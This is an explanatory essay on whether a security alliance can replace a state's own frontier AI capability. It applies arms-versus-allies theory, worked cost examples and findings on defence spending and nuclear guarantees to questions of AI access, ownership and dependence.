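# Can an alliance substitute for a state's own frontier AI?

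## Security from arms, security from allies, and the question about AI

A state can make itself safer in two main ways. It can build up its own armed forces, or it can form an alliance, which is a formal promise between states to help one another in a conflict. A country with a strong and trustworthy ally can often get by with a smaller army, and some American allies also chose not to build nuclear weapons. Advanced artificial intelligence now raises a similar choice. A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable systems, and governments elsewhere have to decide whether they need their own or can rely on a friendly country that has them.

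### Arms and allies

States look after their own security because no higher authority does it for them. A shopkeeper whose supplier breaks a contract can sue, and a court can seize the supplier's goods, but a state whose neighbour invades has no comparable authority to turn to. The United Nations can condemn the invasion, but it has no army of its own, and any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can block action. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, meaning only that no government stands above states. Kenneth Waltz built a theory on it in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states that want to survive under anarchy try to keep rivals from growing strong enough to dominate them, which he called balancing.

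Internal balancing draws on the state's own resources. Waltz listed a bigger economy, a stronger military and cleverer strategy. External balancing means strengthening or enlarging one's own alliance, or weakening the opponent's. Hans Morgenthau made much the same distinction in 1948, writing that a state can add to its own power, add the power of other nations to it, or keep that power away from its adversary. *Arms versus Democratic Allies* (DiGiuseppe and Poast, 2016) starts from this passage.

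Waltz's list includes the economy, but scholars tend to leave it out when they measure arms against allies. DiGiuseppe and Poast define "internal arms" as domestic measures that raise a state's relative military capability, such as spending more, developing technology or enlarging the armed forces, and they test their argument with military spending data. That is reasonable for their purpose. But while an allied army can plausibly substitute for a missing one, nothing in Waltz's scheme implies the same of an economy. From here on, "arms" refers only to military means that a state builds, controls and pays for itself.

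A security guarantee is a promise by one state, the guarantor, to defend another, usually by treaty. In the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, NATO's founding treaty, the members agreed to treat an armed attack on any of them as an attack on all. The US-Japan treaty of 1960 commits the United States to respond to an attack on territory that Japan administers. Such promises are valuable mostly because they prevent attacks. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it, and extended deterrence means making that threat on an ally's behalf.

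Anarchy makes states want protection, but it also means that no one can enforce an alliance treaty. A protected state therefore always runs some risk of abandonment, which is an ally's failure to deliver what it promised, and DiGiuseppe and Poast expect the state to keep some arms as insurance. They call arms and allies imperfect substitutes. Substitution here means having less of one source of security because another supplies the same service. It is imperfect because an ally never supplies quite all of that service.

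### What frontier AI is and who builds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, along with the computing power and skills needed to build them. Because the models are general-purpose, a single one can write software, summarise a court ruling and search a computer system for weaknesses. This makes it hard to classify frontier models as military or civilian.

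Developers train these models by running enormous quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the output is good. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private and let customers send requests over the internet, while other developers publish theirs. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run. Four of the five developers on Lambert's slide are Chinese: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu.

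US companies lead in frontier AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States. Over that period, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and never by less than four. The United States still led in November 2026, when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on the same index.

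*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days back to the first publicly available closed model that reached its score on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Three months is probably the low end of the range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months, as of October 2026, for skill at cyberattack and cyberdefence, which bears more directly on national security than general test scores do. Raschka adds that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models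 they kept private, in which case the lag behind their best models is longer than any of these figures.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues, leaving about 18% for all other countries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) found a similar concentration of computing power, talent and data, and concluded that mid-sized economies probably cannot build frontier AI independently. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly concludes that no middle power, meaning an influential country that is not a superpower, can match American or Chinese capabilities alone. France's Mistral is one of the better-known developers in an allied country. Grimm's *Getting frontier access* reports that Mistral's Medium 3.5 model performs worse than GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, and costs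 fourteen times as much.

Most of the states that might want an ally's protection have no frontier AI programme to give up. An ally that asked them to forgo frontier AI would be asking them to drop an ambition, or an option they might want later, and putting a value on that is much harder than counting warheads.

### What giving up frontier AI could mean

A government that asks another to give up frontier AI could be asking it to stop building frontier models, to stop owning and running them, or to stop using them at all. An ally would have to make up for a very different loss in each case.

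Building a frontier model means training one. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) studies how states might agree to limits and later relax them, using a ceiling on training compute as its working case. Such a ceiling would not restrict the use of models, and Finke observes that better data and algorithms would continue to improve them. A state that gave up only building could immediately buy access to American models or download Chinese ones.

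If its ally turned unfriendly, a state that had pledged not to build frontier AI might have neither the people nor the data centres to replace the ally's models. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) argue that Europe should guard against this by keeping the ability to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis, without competing at the frontier in ordinary times. How much a state gives up by making the pledge depends largely on whether the pledge permits this standby capacity, since a state that kept it would give up rather little.

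A state can be home to an AI developer without owning any of its models, and it can own and run a model it did not build. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI lists it under both Britain and the United States, but the models belong to Google and the British state owns none of them. A state that has never trained a model can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it in a national data centre, and no foreign government can switch it off from abroad. That state would be some months behind the frontier. An agreement against owning "frontier" models would not apply to it unless the drafters set the threshold below the best open-weight models.

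Some proposals would restrict ownership of AI by controlling chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by researchers, aimed at AI far more capable than people. In its first article, the parties agree not to develop or deploy such a system. A separate provision in that article allows only parties to own or operate the AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would bar a state from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Developers use much the same chips to train and run models, so a state that loses the chips loses much of its ability to own and run models, along with its ability to build them.

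A state can also share ownership of frontier AI. Uppsala University (2026) describes a partnership in which a small group of countries would share the costs and key decisions of building frontier models. Sweden, for instance, might contribute low-carbon electricity and research talent while others contribute computing power. Members would have assured access to their own models and a say in how to train and control them. Each country would therefore still have frontier AI, but would share it with the other members.

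A state that owns no part of a frontier model can still have access to one that another country's company or government builds and controls. Access can fail. In June 2026, two leading US models became unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the US government, which prompted Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). But while access lasts, the state still has the software, the research help and the cyberdefence.

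Giving up **use** means giving up all of that, and hardly anyone recommends it to a middle power. Ward-Jackson and McBride think Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier, but must spread AI through its economies, public services and governments or fall behind those that do. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, also separates using AI from building it. Attackers will use strong models, so a country that defends itself with weaker ones accepts a dangerous gap, but Leicht thinks it is a mistake to conclude that the country must build its own. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more pessimistic: states that cannot build frontier models must choose between dependency, if they adopt American or Chinese systems, and weakness, if they don't. A ban on use would leave them with weakness, and a guarantor would then have to make up for lost income as well as lost defences.

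States that accepted nuclear restraint agreed not to make or acquire the bomb. By analogy, forgoing frontier AI most naturally means agreeing not to build or own frontier models. A stricter version would also bar their use. The nuclear case offers little guidance on the stricter version, because a protected state benefits from its ally's bombs without anyone setting one off, whereas nearly all the benefit of an AI model comes from running it.

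### The question, and whether anyone has offered the bargain

If an ally's promise can replace a tank or a bomb, can it replace a frontier AI programme?

The case for relying on an ally is that frontier AI matters to a state's security as a weapon and as a defence against weapons, and a strong ally can use it in both ways for a state that has none. The case against is that frontier AI is more like wealth, part of the productive capacity that earns a country's income and later funds its arms, and an ally can protect a country's wealth but can't replace it. OpenAI, writing on international security, gives some historical support for the comparison with wealth, arguing that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this reading of history because it sells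 a general-purpose technology, though that doesn't make the reading wrong.

No government appears to have offered another protection in return for forgoing frontier AI. The closest existing arrangement may be the Pax Silica declaration of November 2026, though it differs considerably. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, the United States and nine partners set up five working groups to coordinate the protection of strategic technologies and critical infrastructure, with no immediate trade restrictions. NATO has mostly kept frontier AI off its formal agenda. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* cites an official who expected AI and cyber to get only brief mentions in the closing statement of the July 2026 meeting, and a former NATO cyber policy leader who said allies avoid formally discussing topics they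 disagree on.

Analysts have come closer than governments. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) sets out an argument for countries to seek "protection" through close access to American or Chinese technology. In return, a country would align itself with a superpower, but it would remain free to build what it can. Belfield pairs chip restrictions with a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs, so the allies would get a share in a programme as well as a promise.

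*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reverses the bargain by placing the restraint on the leading state. That state promises, for example, not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, and in return the lagging states let it continue developing AI. The guarantees would rely on mechanisms in the AI hardware itself. According to the paper, the promise covers only the dangers that people can foresee when they make it, and by the time an unforeseen one appears, the lagging state could be at a massive disadvantage in technology and in its economy as a whole.

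## How a state chooses between arms and allies

Political scientists usually model this choice as a trade-off among several things a government wants. Michael Altfeld's 1984 article *The Decision to Ally* set out an early version with three goods: security, civilian wealth and autonomy. Civilian wealth is the income left for households, businesses and public services after military spending. Autonomy is the government's freedom to follow its own policies. A government can gain security by acquiring arms, which reduces civilian wealth, or by forming an alliance, which reduces its autonomy.

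### What a unit of security costs

A state's spending on arms appears in its budget, but what it gives up for an alliance is harder to see. Morrow (1993), in *Arms versus allies*, describes this sacrifice as abandoning interests that conflict with those of the ally. A government might have to drop a territorial claim, for example, or stop trading with the ally's enemy. Duffield (2012), in *Alliances*, adds dependence as another drawback, and expects states to ally when they cannot match a rival alone or when doing so would be a greater burden than an alliance.

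Most states use both routes, so the useful comparison is between the costs of one more unit of security from each. Suppose that one more unit of arms adds *a* units of security and uses up *w* units of wealth, while one more concession to an ally adds *b* units of security and uses up *q* units of autonomy. Let V(S), V(W) and V(A) stand for the value that the government places on one more unit of security, wealth and autonomy. The government should keep arming until the security it gains is worth only as much as the wealth it gives up:

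V(S) × a = V(W) × w

By the same reasoning, it should keep making concessions until

V(S) × b = V(A) × q

Solving both equations for V(S) and setting the results equal gives

V(W) × w / a = V(A) × q / b

The left side is the cost of the last unit of security from arms, and the right side is the cost of the last unit from the alliance. Morrow gets this condition from Altfeld's equations by the same step. If the two sides differed, the government could be just as safe at a lower total cost. For example, if the last unit from arms cost more, the government could cut its arms a little and concede a little more to its ally.

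The condition applies only to states that use both arms and alliances. A state should stay out of alliances if even the first concession would hurt it more than arming would, but Duffield notes that a small state with few resources may have no option except an alliance.

### A worked example

Suppose a state has an income of 100 and needs 8 units of security, each of which costs 1 to produce with the state's own arms. Without allies, it spends 8 and keeps 92.

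An ally now offers to commit forces worth *g* = 10 units of security. The state doubts that it would get all of this help in a war, so it counts on only 40% of it. This share is the ally's reliability, *r*. The alliance therefore supplies *rg* = 0.4 × 10 = 4 units of security. The state spends 4 to provide the other 4 itself, and keeps 96.

In return, the state gives up some freedom to set its own policy. Suppose it would pay 2 units of income, the autonomy cost *k*, to have that freedom back. Subtracting *k* leaves the state as well off as if it had an income of 94 and no obligations, which is 2 units more than it would have alone.

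More generally, the state ends up with

100 − (8 − rg) − k = 92 + rg − k

as long as rg is no more than 8, since the state has no use for further security in this example. The alliance pays only if rg > k. With g = 10 and k = 2, the ally's reliability must exceed 0.2.

| Ally's reliability (r) | Security from the ally (rg) | Spending on arms | Income kept | Value after autonomy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
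| No alliance | 0 | 8 | 92 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 7 | 93 | 91 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 94 | 92 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 96 | 94 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 99.5 | 97.5 |

A state with a very unreliable ally (r = 0.1) spends less on arms than it would alone but is worse off, because it gives up 2 in autonomy to save 1 in money. So a fall in military spending after a state joins an alliance shows that the state is substituting the alliance for arms, but not that it benefits from doing so.

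In the example, the state can only accept or refuse the alliance as a package. If it could negotiate each concession separately, it would reach Altfeld's mix. Suppose it offers the least painful concessions first, so that it gives up 0.2 in autonomy for the first unit of protection, 0.4 for the second, 0.6 for the third, 0.8 for the fourth, 1.0 for the fifth and 1.2 for the sixth. It gives up 2 in total for the first four units, as before. The loss for the fifth equals the cost of a unit of arms, so the state has no reason to prefer one to the other. The loss for the sixth is greater than the cost of a unit of arms, so a sensible government would refuse the concession and buy the arms.

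k is the least certain number here. Arms have market prices, but a government has to judge for itself what a foreign base or an abandoned territorial claim is worth, and a later government may judge differently.

### Abandonment and entrapment

*Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch, 2010) reports two estimates of how often allies keep their commitments. An influential study from 1980 found that only 27% did. Later researchers read the treaties more closely and put the rate at about 75%. Many treaties oblige an ally to fight only in particular circumstances, and the earlier study had counted some allies as defaulting when they had never promised to help in that kind of war.

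At the lower rate, the alliance in the example would barely be worth having, with a net gain of 0.7. At the higher rate, the gain would be 5.5. Neither rate is quite the r that a government needs. Researchers can observe whether an ally keeps its promise only after a war breaks out, and rivals are less likely to attack a state if they expect its allies to fight, so weaker promises are probably over-represented in the wars that do happen. A government also needs to know how reliable one particular ally is, and it can learn little about that from an average over two centuries of treaties.

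Multiplying g by r also leaves out risk. A reliability of 0.4 could mean that the ally will certainly send 4 units of force, or that it has a 40% chance of sending all 10 and a 60% chance of sending none. The average is the same, but in the second case the state has 14 units of security if the ally comes and only 4 if it doesn't, when it needs 8. Most governments would be much less comfortable with that gamble, and would keep more than 4 units of arms to guard against abandonment. DiGiuseppe and Poast expect states to keep extra arms as insurance, an idea they draw from Gerald Sorokin's 1994 work on the best mix of arms and allies. They also note that even a faithful ally takes time to mobilise. A state needs some forces of its own to hold out until help arrives, so it would be unwise to go down to the half unit of arms in the last row of the table.

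A government can also ask why its ally would keep a promise that no court can enforce. Bloch describes a family of models that address this question using three countries (a challenger, its target and the target's possible ally). The target and the ally first decide whether to form an alliance. Maintaining it burdens both of them, for example through joint exercises or lost autonomy. The challenger then decides whether to attack, the target whether to resist, and the ally whether to help.

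In Morrow's 1994 version, the ally knows how much a war would hurt it and the challenger doesn't. An ally that would lose fairly little in a war has a reason to take on the burdens of an alliance, because doing so shows the challenger that it would fight. An ally that would lose a great deal would not help anyway, so it doesn't take them on. The challenger can learn from seeing an alliance form only because of these burdens. Without them, an ally with no intention of fighting could sign a treaty too. In Alastair Smith's version, the treaty instead changes the ally's incentives, because an ally that breaks its word loses honour or reputation. James Fearon later compared the two mechanisms and found that tying one's own hands, as the ally does in Smith's version, deters more effectively than signalling.

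An ally that is very likely to help faces the opposite danger, entrapment, which means being drawn into its partner's war. Bloch treats this as moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear some of the consequences, because a state with a strong backer may pick fights it would otherwise avoid. Glenn Snyder, who analysed both dangers in the 1980s, called the resulting choice the alliance security dilemma. Firm support makes an ally less likely to leave but may make it bolder. Holding back restrains the ally but gives it a reason to look for other allies.

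An alliance can also entrap the state by drawing it into an ally's war. If the alliance in the example brings a 5% chance of joining a war in which the state would lose 20, the expected loss is 1. The alliance is then worth 93 instead of 94, and the ally's reliability must exceed 0.3 for the state to gain.

The two dangers are connected, because one state may escape entrapment by abandoning another. Rubin (2026) uses Snyder's idea to argue that a state may rightly break a promise of collective defence if it reasonably believes that its ally is very likely to entrap it soon, and if it can't lower that risk by telling the ally about its concerns. A protected state that accepts this view should treat r as depending partly on its own conduct, since its guarantor is more likely to come if that state hasn't provoked the war.

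### Why a strong state would offer protection

So far the ally has been willing to offer 10 units of force for concessions worth 2. Morrow's 1991 article *Alliances and Asymmetry* explains what the stronger side gains. According to Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*, Morrow defined security as a state's ability to preserve the arrangements it already likes, and autonomy as its freedom to pursue changes it wants. A great power can usually protect itself but wants to change things far from home, while a small state may have no such ambitions but fear its neighbour. Each has something the other values more, so they can trade.

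Morrow calls an alliance asymmetric when one member gains security and the other gains autonomy. A great power might gain autonomy through military bases from which it can project force, or through influence over the smaller state's foreign and domestic policies. Palmer and David's *Multiple goals or deterrence* builds on this idea by treating alliances as a way for states to transfer foreign policy goods to one another, so members of the same alliance can have joined for quite different reasons.

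Japan's postwar alliance with the United States fits this description well. The 1960 treaty lets American forces use bases in Japan to protect the country and maintain security in the wider region. Under the Yoshida Doctrine, Japan kept its forces light, relied on the United States for protection and concentrated on economic growth. In the example's terms, Japan accepted k so that it could spend less on arms.

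Morrow expected such unequal alliances to outlast alliances between equals. When two equal allies pool their armies, a change in either one's strength means they have to renegotiate who gets what. A small ally that provides bases can keep providing them whether its own army grows or shrinks. Morrow's data covered 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965.

Miyaoka thinks this account leaves out much of what happened in Japan. The United States wanted its allies to contribute security as well as autonomy, and a Senate resolution of 1948 required them to practise "self-help and mutual aid". Japan's military spending rose in most decades after 1960, and its forces took on more kinds of tasks alongside American forces. Morrow had predicted that an ally would ask for more autonomy as its military strength grew. But Japan did not get its autonomy back as it contributed more to the alliance. The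 area of American bases in Japan barely changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and Japan began to pay part of the cost of stationing American troops.

One of Miyaoka's explanations is that the bases also protect Japan. The Japanese government regards American troops on its soil as a tripwire, because an attacker would probably hit them and so bring the United States into the war. DiGiuseppe and Poast likewise observe that an ally can ease fears of abandonment by stationing troops in the country it protects. If this is right, r and k are not independent, although the example assumed they were. Suppose hosting bases raises the autonomy cost from 2 to 3 but also raises the ally's reliability from 0.4 to 0.6. The ally then supplies 6 units of security, the state spends 2 on arms, and the alliance is worth 95 instead of 94, so the state gains from the larger concession.

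Dependence can also raise the autonomy cost after the state has cut its forces. In the example, the alliance is worth keeping at any k below 4, so a guarantor that originally asked for 2 could later ask for almost 4 before the state would prefer to rearm and leave. If rearming took years, the guarantor could ask for even more, because the state would be unsafe in the meantime. *With or without you (2025)* describes smaller states that willingly trade some autonomy for a great power's protection but still try to limit their dependence on it. One way to do so is to keep some capacity to rearm, even though this looks wasteful while the alliance is going well.

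Governments also have to consider how long an alliance will last. Duffield calculates that defensive alliances between 1815 and 2003 lasted 13.4 years on average but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.1 years. Alliances formed between 1945 and 1995 averaged 17.7 years, and the true figure must be higher because many of them were still in force when the data ended. A state therefore can't plan on decades of protection, though it may get them.

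### Opposition at home

The models so far treat the state as a single person weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each option, but governments also have to keep the support of people who disagree about those drawbacks. Morrow's 1993 article starts by observing that both routes to security create domestic opponents. Higher military spending takes money away from other uses, and an alliance means giving up foreign policy aims that some groups care about. Governments then prefer the route that does them less political damage, even if the other would provide more security.

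Morrow's main case is the failure of Austria and France to ally against Prussia in the 1860s. Prussia was uniting Germany under its own leadership and threatened both. Theories based on the balance of power or on whether military technology favours attack or defence predict that Austria and France should have joined forces. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, then led the German states to victory over France in 1870 and 1871.

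Morrow argues that arming separately was politically easier for both France and Austria than forming an alliance would have been. Italy made an alliance difficult. France had fought Austria in 1859 in support of Italian unification, while Austria still ruled Venetia and saw Italian nationalism as a threat to its multinational empire. To form an alliance, at least one of them would have had to give ground on an issue that mattered a great deal at home. European states did rearm heavily in these years, and *Land Armaments in Europe, 1860-1914* identifies 1866 to 1870 as one of three periods of intense competition in land forces before the First World War.

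Domestic opposition can change a government's choice between arms and allies. If a concession to the ally would anger so many supporters that the government counts it as a loss of 5, an alliance that supplies 4 units of security is not worth having, and the government arms alone. If taxpayers resist military spending so strongly that each unit of arms counts as a loss of 1.5, getting the same 4 units from an ally spares the government a loss of 6.

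This kind of explanation is hard to test because political difficulty is hard to observe. If the only evidence that an alliance was too difficult politically is that the government didn't form one, the theory can explain any outcome. Morrow's use of histories of French public opinion, elections and army reform helps because they record opposition separately from the final decision. France avoided a politically awkward alliance and then lost the war, which also shows that a politically easy policy can be a poor one.

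Kimball (2009), in *Explaining the Relationship between Foreign Policy Substitution & the Distributional Dilemma*, describes how voters can push a government towards an alliance. In Kimball's model, a government divides a fixed budget between national security and social spending. If voters demand more social spending, the government has to cut its forces and accept a loss of security. But if an alliance can supply at least that much security at a cost smaller than the loss, the government can meet the voters' demand without becoming less safe.

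Suppose voters in the example want 3 more units spent on pensions. Alone, the state would have to cut its arms from 8 to 5, leaving it 3 units short of the security it needs. The alliance supplies 4 units of security in exchange for 2 units of autonomy, so the state can fund the pensions and remain fully protected. Kimball argues that an alliance is also faster because new weapons take time to build and budgets are hard to rearrange. Alliances should especially attract leaders who need the support of many people to stay in office, since these leaders have to provide services for the whole public instead of favours for a few. Kimball's statistical analysis of the period after 1950 supports the argument.

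Kimball counts more drawbacks to an alliance than the loss of autonomy in the example. They include abandonment, entrapment, the chance that other states will form a rival alliance, and the embarrassment of a leader who seems to rely on a foreign patron. But Kimball infers from an alliance's existence that its benefits exceeded these drawbacks. That rules out the bad bargain with the very unreliable ally, and governments surely make bad bargains sometimes. Kimball also assumes that every state can find a suitable partner in any given year, and admits that this is a strong assumption.

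### The mix when threats grow

In *Arms Versus Alliances*, Conybeare (1994) asks whether there is a best ratio of a state's own arms to its allies' arms, and draws on corporate finance for an answer. A company can raise money by borrowing (debt) or by selling shares (equity). A state can likewise raise military resources from its own citizens or from allies who pledge theirs. Conybeare compares arms to debt and allies to equity.

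According to the classical theory of finance, the mix of debt and equity does not affect a company's value under ideal conditions. Borrowing makes the shares riskier, so shareholders ask for a higher return, which offsets the apparent lower cost of debt. Applied to states, this would mean that no ratio of arms to allies is better than any other, and that allies expect more from the alliance as the state relies more on arms. In the worked example, the mix would be irrelevant if a unit of security always cost the state exactly the same from the ally as from arms.

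Later theories of finance give reasons why a company's mix of debt and equity matters. For example, a heavily indebted company is more likely to go bankrupt, so a company in a risky business should borrow less. For a state, these theories imply that the ratio of arms to allies should fall when arming becomes more costly at home or the state's military situation becomes riskier. Conybeare tested both sets of ideas on historical data. The results went against the claim that the mix of arms and allies is irrelevant, and suggested that states adjust it in response to risk.

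This is consistent with the earlier point that a risk of abandonment leads states to hold more arms, because doubt about an ally makes that ally less useful, while a dangerous rival makes allies more useful.

A growing threat can also hide substitution, because a state may build arms and seek allies at the same time. DiGiuseppe and Poast suggest that states under a serious threat may do this, and give the example of France in the 1890s, which allied with Russia out of a shared fear of Germany. Suppose a state has 8 units of arms and no allies, and a rival's growth means it now needs 16 units of security. It joins an alliance, gets 4 units from its ally and raises its own arms to 12. Arms and allies seem to go together because the state gained both, but without the ally it would have needed 16 units of arms. This is one reason statistical tests of substitution have to account for threats.

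### Why giving up arms costs a state nothing but security

The comparison between rg and k assumes that states want arms only for the security they provide. DiGiuseppe and Poast make this assumption explicit, using a word from the economists William Nordhaus and James Tobin, who called military spending a "regrettable". People pay for an army because they don't want to be invaded, and they would gladly spend the money on something else if the danger went away.

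In the example, this assumption keeps the state's income at 100 whether it has 8 units of arms or 4. When the state cuts its forces, it loses only 4 units of security, which the ally replaces. The assumption is roughly true of most weapons. A tank in a depot produces nothing that anyone can sell. Military programmes do create jobs, prestige and sometimes technologies with civilian uses, but governments can usually pursue those aims in other ways. But if the state gave up something that also earned part of its income, it would start with an income below 100, and the ally's 10 units of force would not make up the difference.

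## What protected states have given up: defence spending and nuclear weapons

If an ally's protection can replace arms, states with good allies should have fewer arms than similar states without such allies. This is easiest to check with military budgets, because most governments have reported theirs for decades. Nuclear weapons are harder to study, since few states have tried to build them. But they are a closer comparison to frontier AI, because a state that renounces them does without an entire kind of weapon, while a state that trims its budget only has somewhat less of everything.

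### Defence budgets

Researchers have long disagreed about whether states with allies spend less on defence. In 1987, Most and Siverson expected states to substitute allies for arms, and Sorokin's 1994 study supported this, as did work by Morrow, Conybeare and Kimball. Diehl, also in 1994, found that arms and allies are complements, so a state with more of one tends to have more of the other. Horowitz, Poast and Stam later reached a similar conclusion. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the cases they studied. Diehl looked at rivalries between major powers, and a great power with a dangerous rival has good reason to arm and seek allies at the same time.

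DiGiuseppe and Poast suspected that earlier researchers had also treated reliable and unreliable allies alike. Their data covered 5,889 country-years (one country in one year) from 1950 to 2001. They counted only defence pacts, which oblige members to fight for one another, and left out weaker promises to consult or stay neutral. They classed an ally as a democracy if it scored at least 7 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10.

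In the raw data, states with no defence pact spent an average of 3.5% of GDP on their militaries. States with a democratic ally spent 3.1%, and states with a non-democratic ally spent 5.2%. Among states that formed a pact with a democracy, 53% cut military spending as a share of GDP over the next five years, compared with 35% of those that allied with a non-democracy and 34% of those that formed no alliance.

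These averages could reflect wealth, wars or hostile neighbours as easily as alliances. DiGiuseppe and Poast therefore used a regression to compare the military spending of states with and without allies, controlling for each state's spending the year before, its GDP, its political system, its rivals' spending, any wars it was fighting and how closely its alliance coordinated in peacetime. Overall, defence pacts made no measurable difference to spending. But a state with a democratic ally spent about 5% less at first than a similar state with no ally, while a state with a non-democratic ally spent about 3% more.

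A 5% cut sounds small, but it accumulates because military budgets change slowly. If *b* is the immediate effect on a logarithmic scale and *c* is the share of last year's level that carries over into this year, the eventual effect is

b / (1 − c) = −0.0525 / (1 − 0.903) = −0.54

which means a budget about 42% smaller. Getting there takes decades. In DiGiuseppe and Poast's simulation, a state with a democratic ally spent 39% less after twenty years than a state with no alliances.

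The long-run figure depends heavily on *c*, and the same formula gives quite different answers for other versions of the model. One version compares each country only with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as geography. Another corrects for a possible bias in the carry-over rate.

| Version of the model | Effect at first | Share carried over each year | Long-run effect |
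|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | −5% | 90% | −42% |
| Each country compared only with itself | −5% | 77% | −19% |
| Carry-over rate corrected for bias | −18% | 67% | −44% |

A reliable ally seems to save a state between a fifth and two-fifths of its military budget in the long run. The lower estimate comes from the version of the analysis that best controls for permanent differences between countries.

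Peacetime military coordination may cancel even this saving. DiGiuseppe and Poast score a state 0 if it has no defence pact, 1 if its pact has no provisions for military coordination, and 3 if the pact provides for joint bases or troop placements. Each one-point increase goes with about 2.5% more spending. The 5% cut for having a democratic ally comes from comparing states with the same score, so it overstates the difference from a state with no ally. Compared with that state, one with a democratic ally and no coordination spends about 3% less (−0.0525 + 0.0244 ≈ −0.03), and one with a democratic ally's bases on its soil spends about 2% more (−0.0525 + 3 × 0.0244 ≈ +0.02). When DiGiuseppe and Poast added a separate term for NATO, its members spent about 7% more than otherwise similar states, which cancels the saving from having democratic allies.

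NATO members may still have substituted the alliance's protection for some of their own defence spending. States that coordinate closely probably face serious threats, which can hide substitution, and rivals' spending measures threat only roughly. But how much the most closely protected states saved is much harder to establish than the 39% figure implies.

### Reliable allies, or allies who choose well?

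DiGiuseppe and Poast think democratic allies allow larger savings on defence because they are less likely to abandon a partner. They prefer Michaela Mattes's explanation for this reliability, which is that a defence pact ratified by a legislature often becomes part of the country's law, making it harder for a later government to leave. Another common explanation is that voters punish leaders who break promises. DiGiuseppe and Poast find this weak because some autocrats also answer to an audience, voters may not care about an unimportant ally, and leaders can often escape blame by pointing to new information.

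They also point out that NATO's smaller members were known for free-riding, which means leaving the larger members to bear most of the burden. There was little sign of this in the Warsaw Pact, or in the Arab League before 1979, although the Soviet Union and Egypt were far stronger than their partners.

The Warsaw Pact is an awkward comparison, though, because the Soviet Union could put pressure on its allies' budgets or even control them. High spending in Poland or Hungary needn't mean that those governments doubted Soviet protection. Once DiGiuseppe and Poast accounted for membership of the pact, the higher spending of states with non-democratic allies was no longer statistically significant, but the saving from democratic allies remained.

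Selection is a more serious problem. Democracies choose their allies carefully and bargain hard, so they may end up with partners that would have spent little anyway. Causation could also run the other way, if a government that can't raise its military budget looks for a dependable ally. DiGiuseppe and Poast therefore estimated military spending jointly with the chances of having a democratic ally and a non-democratic one. They found that low spenders were more likely to have democratic allies, but that a democratic ally still lowered spending by about 4%. Their method uses last year's alliances to predict this year's and assumes that last year's alliances have no separate effect on the current budget. That is plausible, because the model already includes last year's spending, but it is hard to check.

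Comparing only protected states removes part of the selection problem. *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (Narang, 2014) examined whether treaty design affected defence spending in 64 states that had a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state between 1950 and 2001. States spent about 16% less on defence, as a share of GDP, if the treaty spelled out the conditions under which it applied, and about 10% less if it also covered economic cooperation. Those with the most integrated military arrangements, such as a joint command or shared bases, spent about 13% less than those with none.

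The last result is the reverse of DiGiuseppe and Poast's finding on peacetime coordination. Narang's preliminary analysis controls only for the number of neighbours a state has, and its result on military integration is statistically weak. These two datasets don't settle whether closer integration lowers an ally's defence budget, though it would be natural to expect integration to reassure the ally.

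### Nuclear guarantees and the decision to build

A nuclear umbrella is a form of extended deterrence in which the guarantor may respond with nuclear weapons to an attack on its ally. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) counts about thirty states that at least considered getting the bomb after 1945. More than half of them were aligned with the United States, and only three had defensive alliances with the Soviet Union. Five of the fourteen NATO allies had considered getting the bomb by the 1970s, compared with one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact.

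These numbers are more likely to arise because the United States protected many of the countries with both a dangerous neighbour and the industry to build a bomb than because American protection makes states want nuclear weapons. This is the selection problem again, and it is worse here because there are so few cases.

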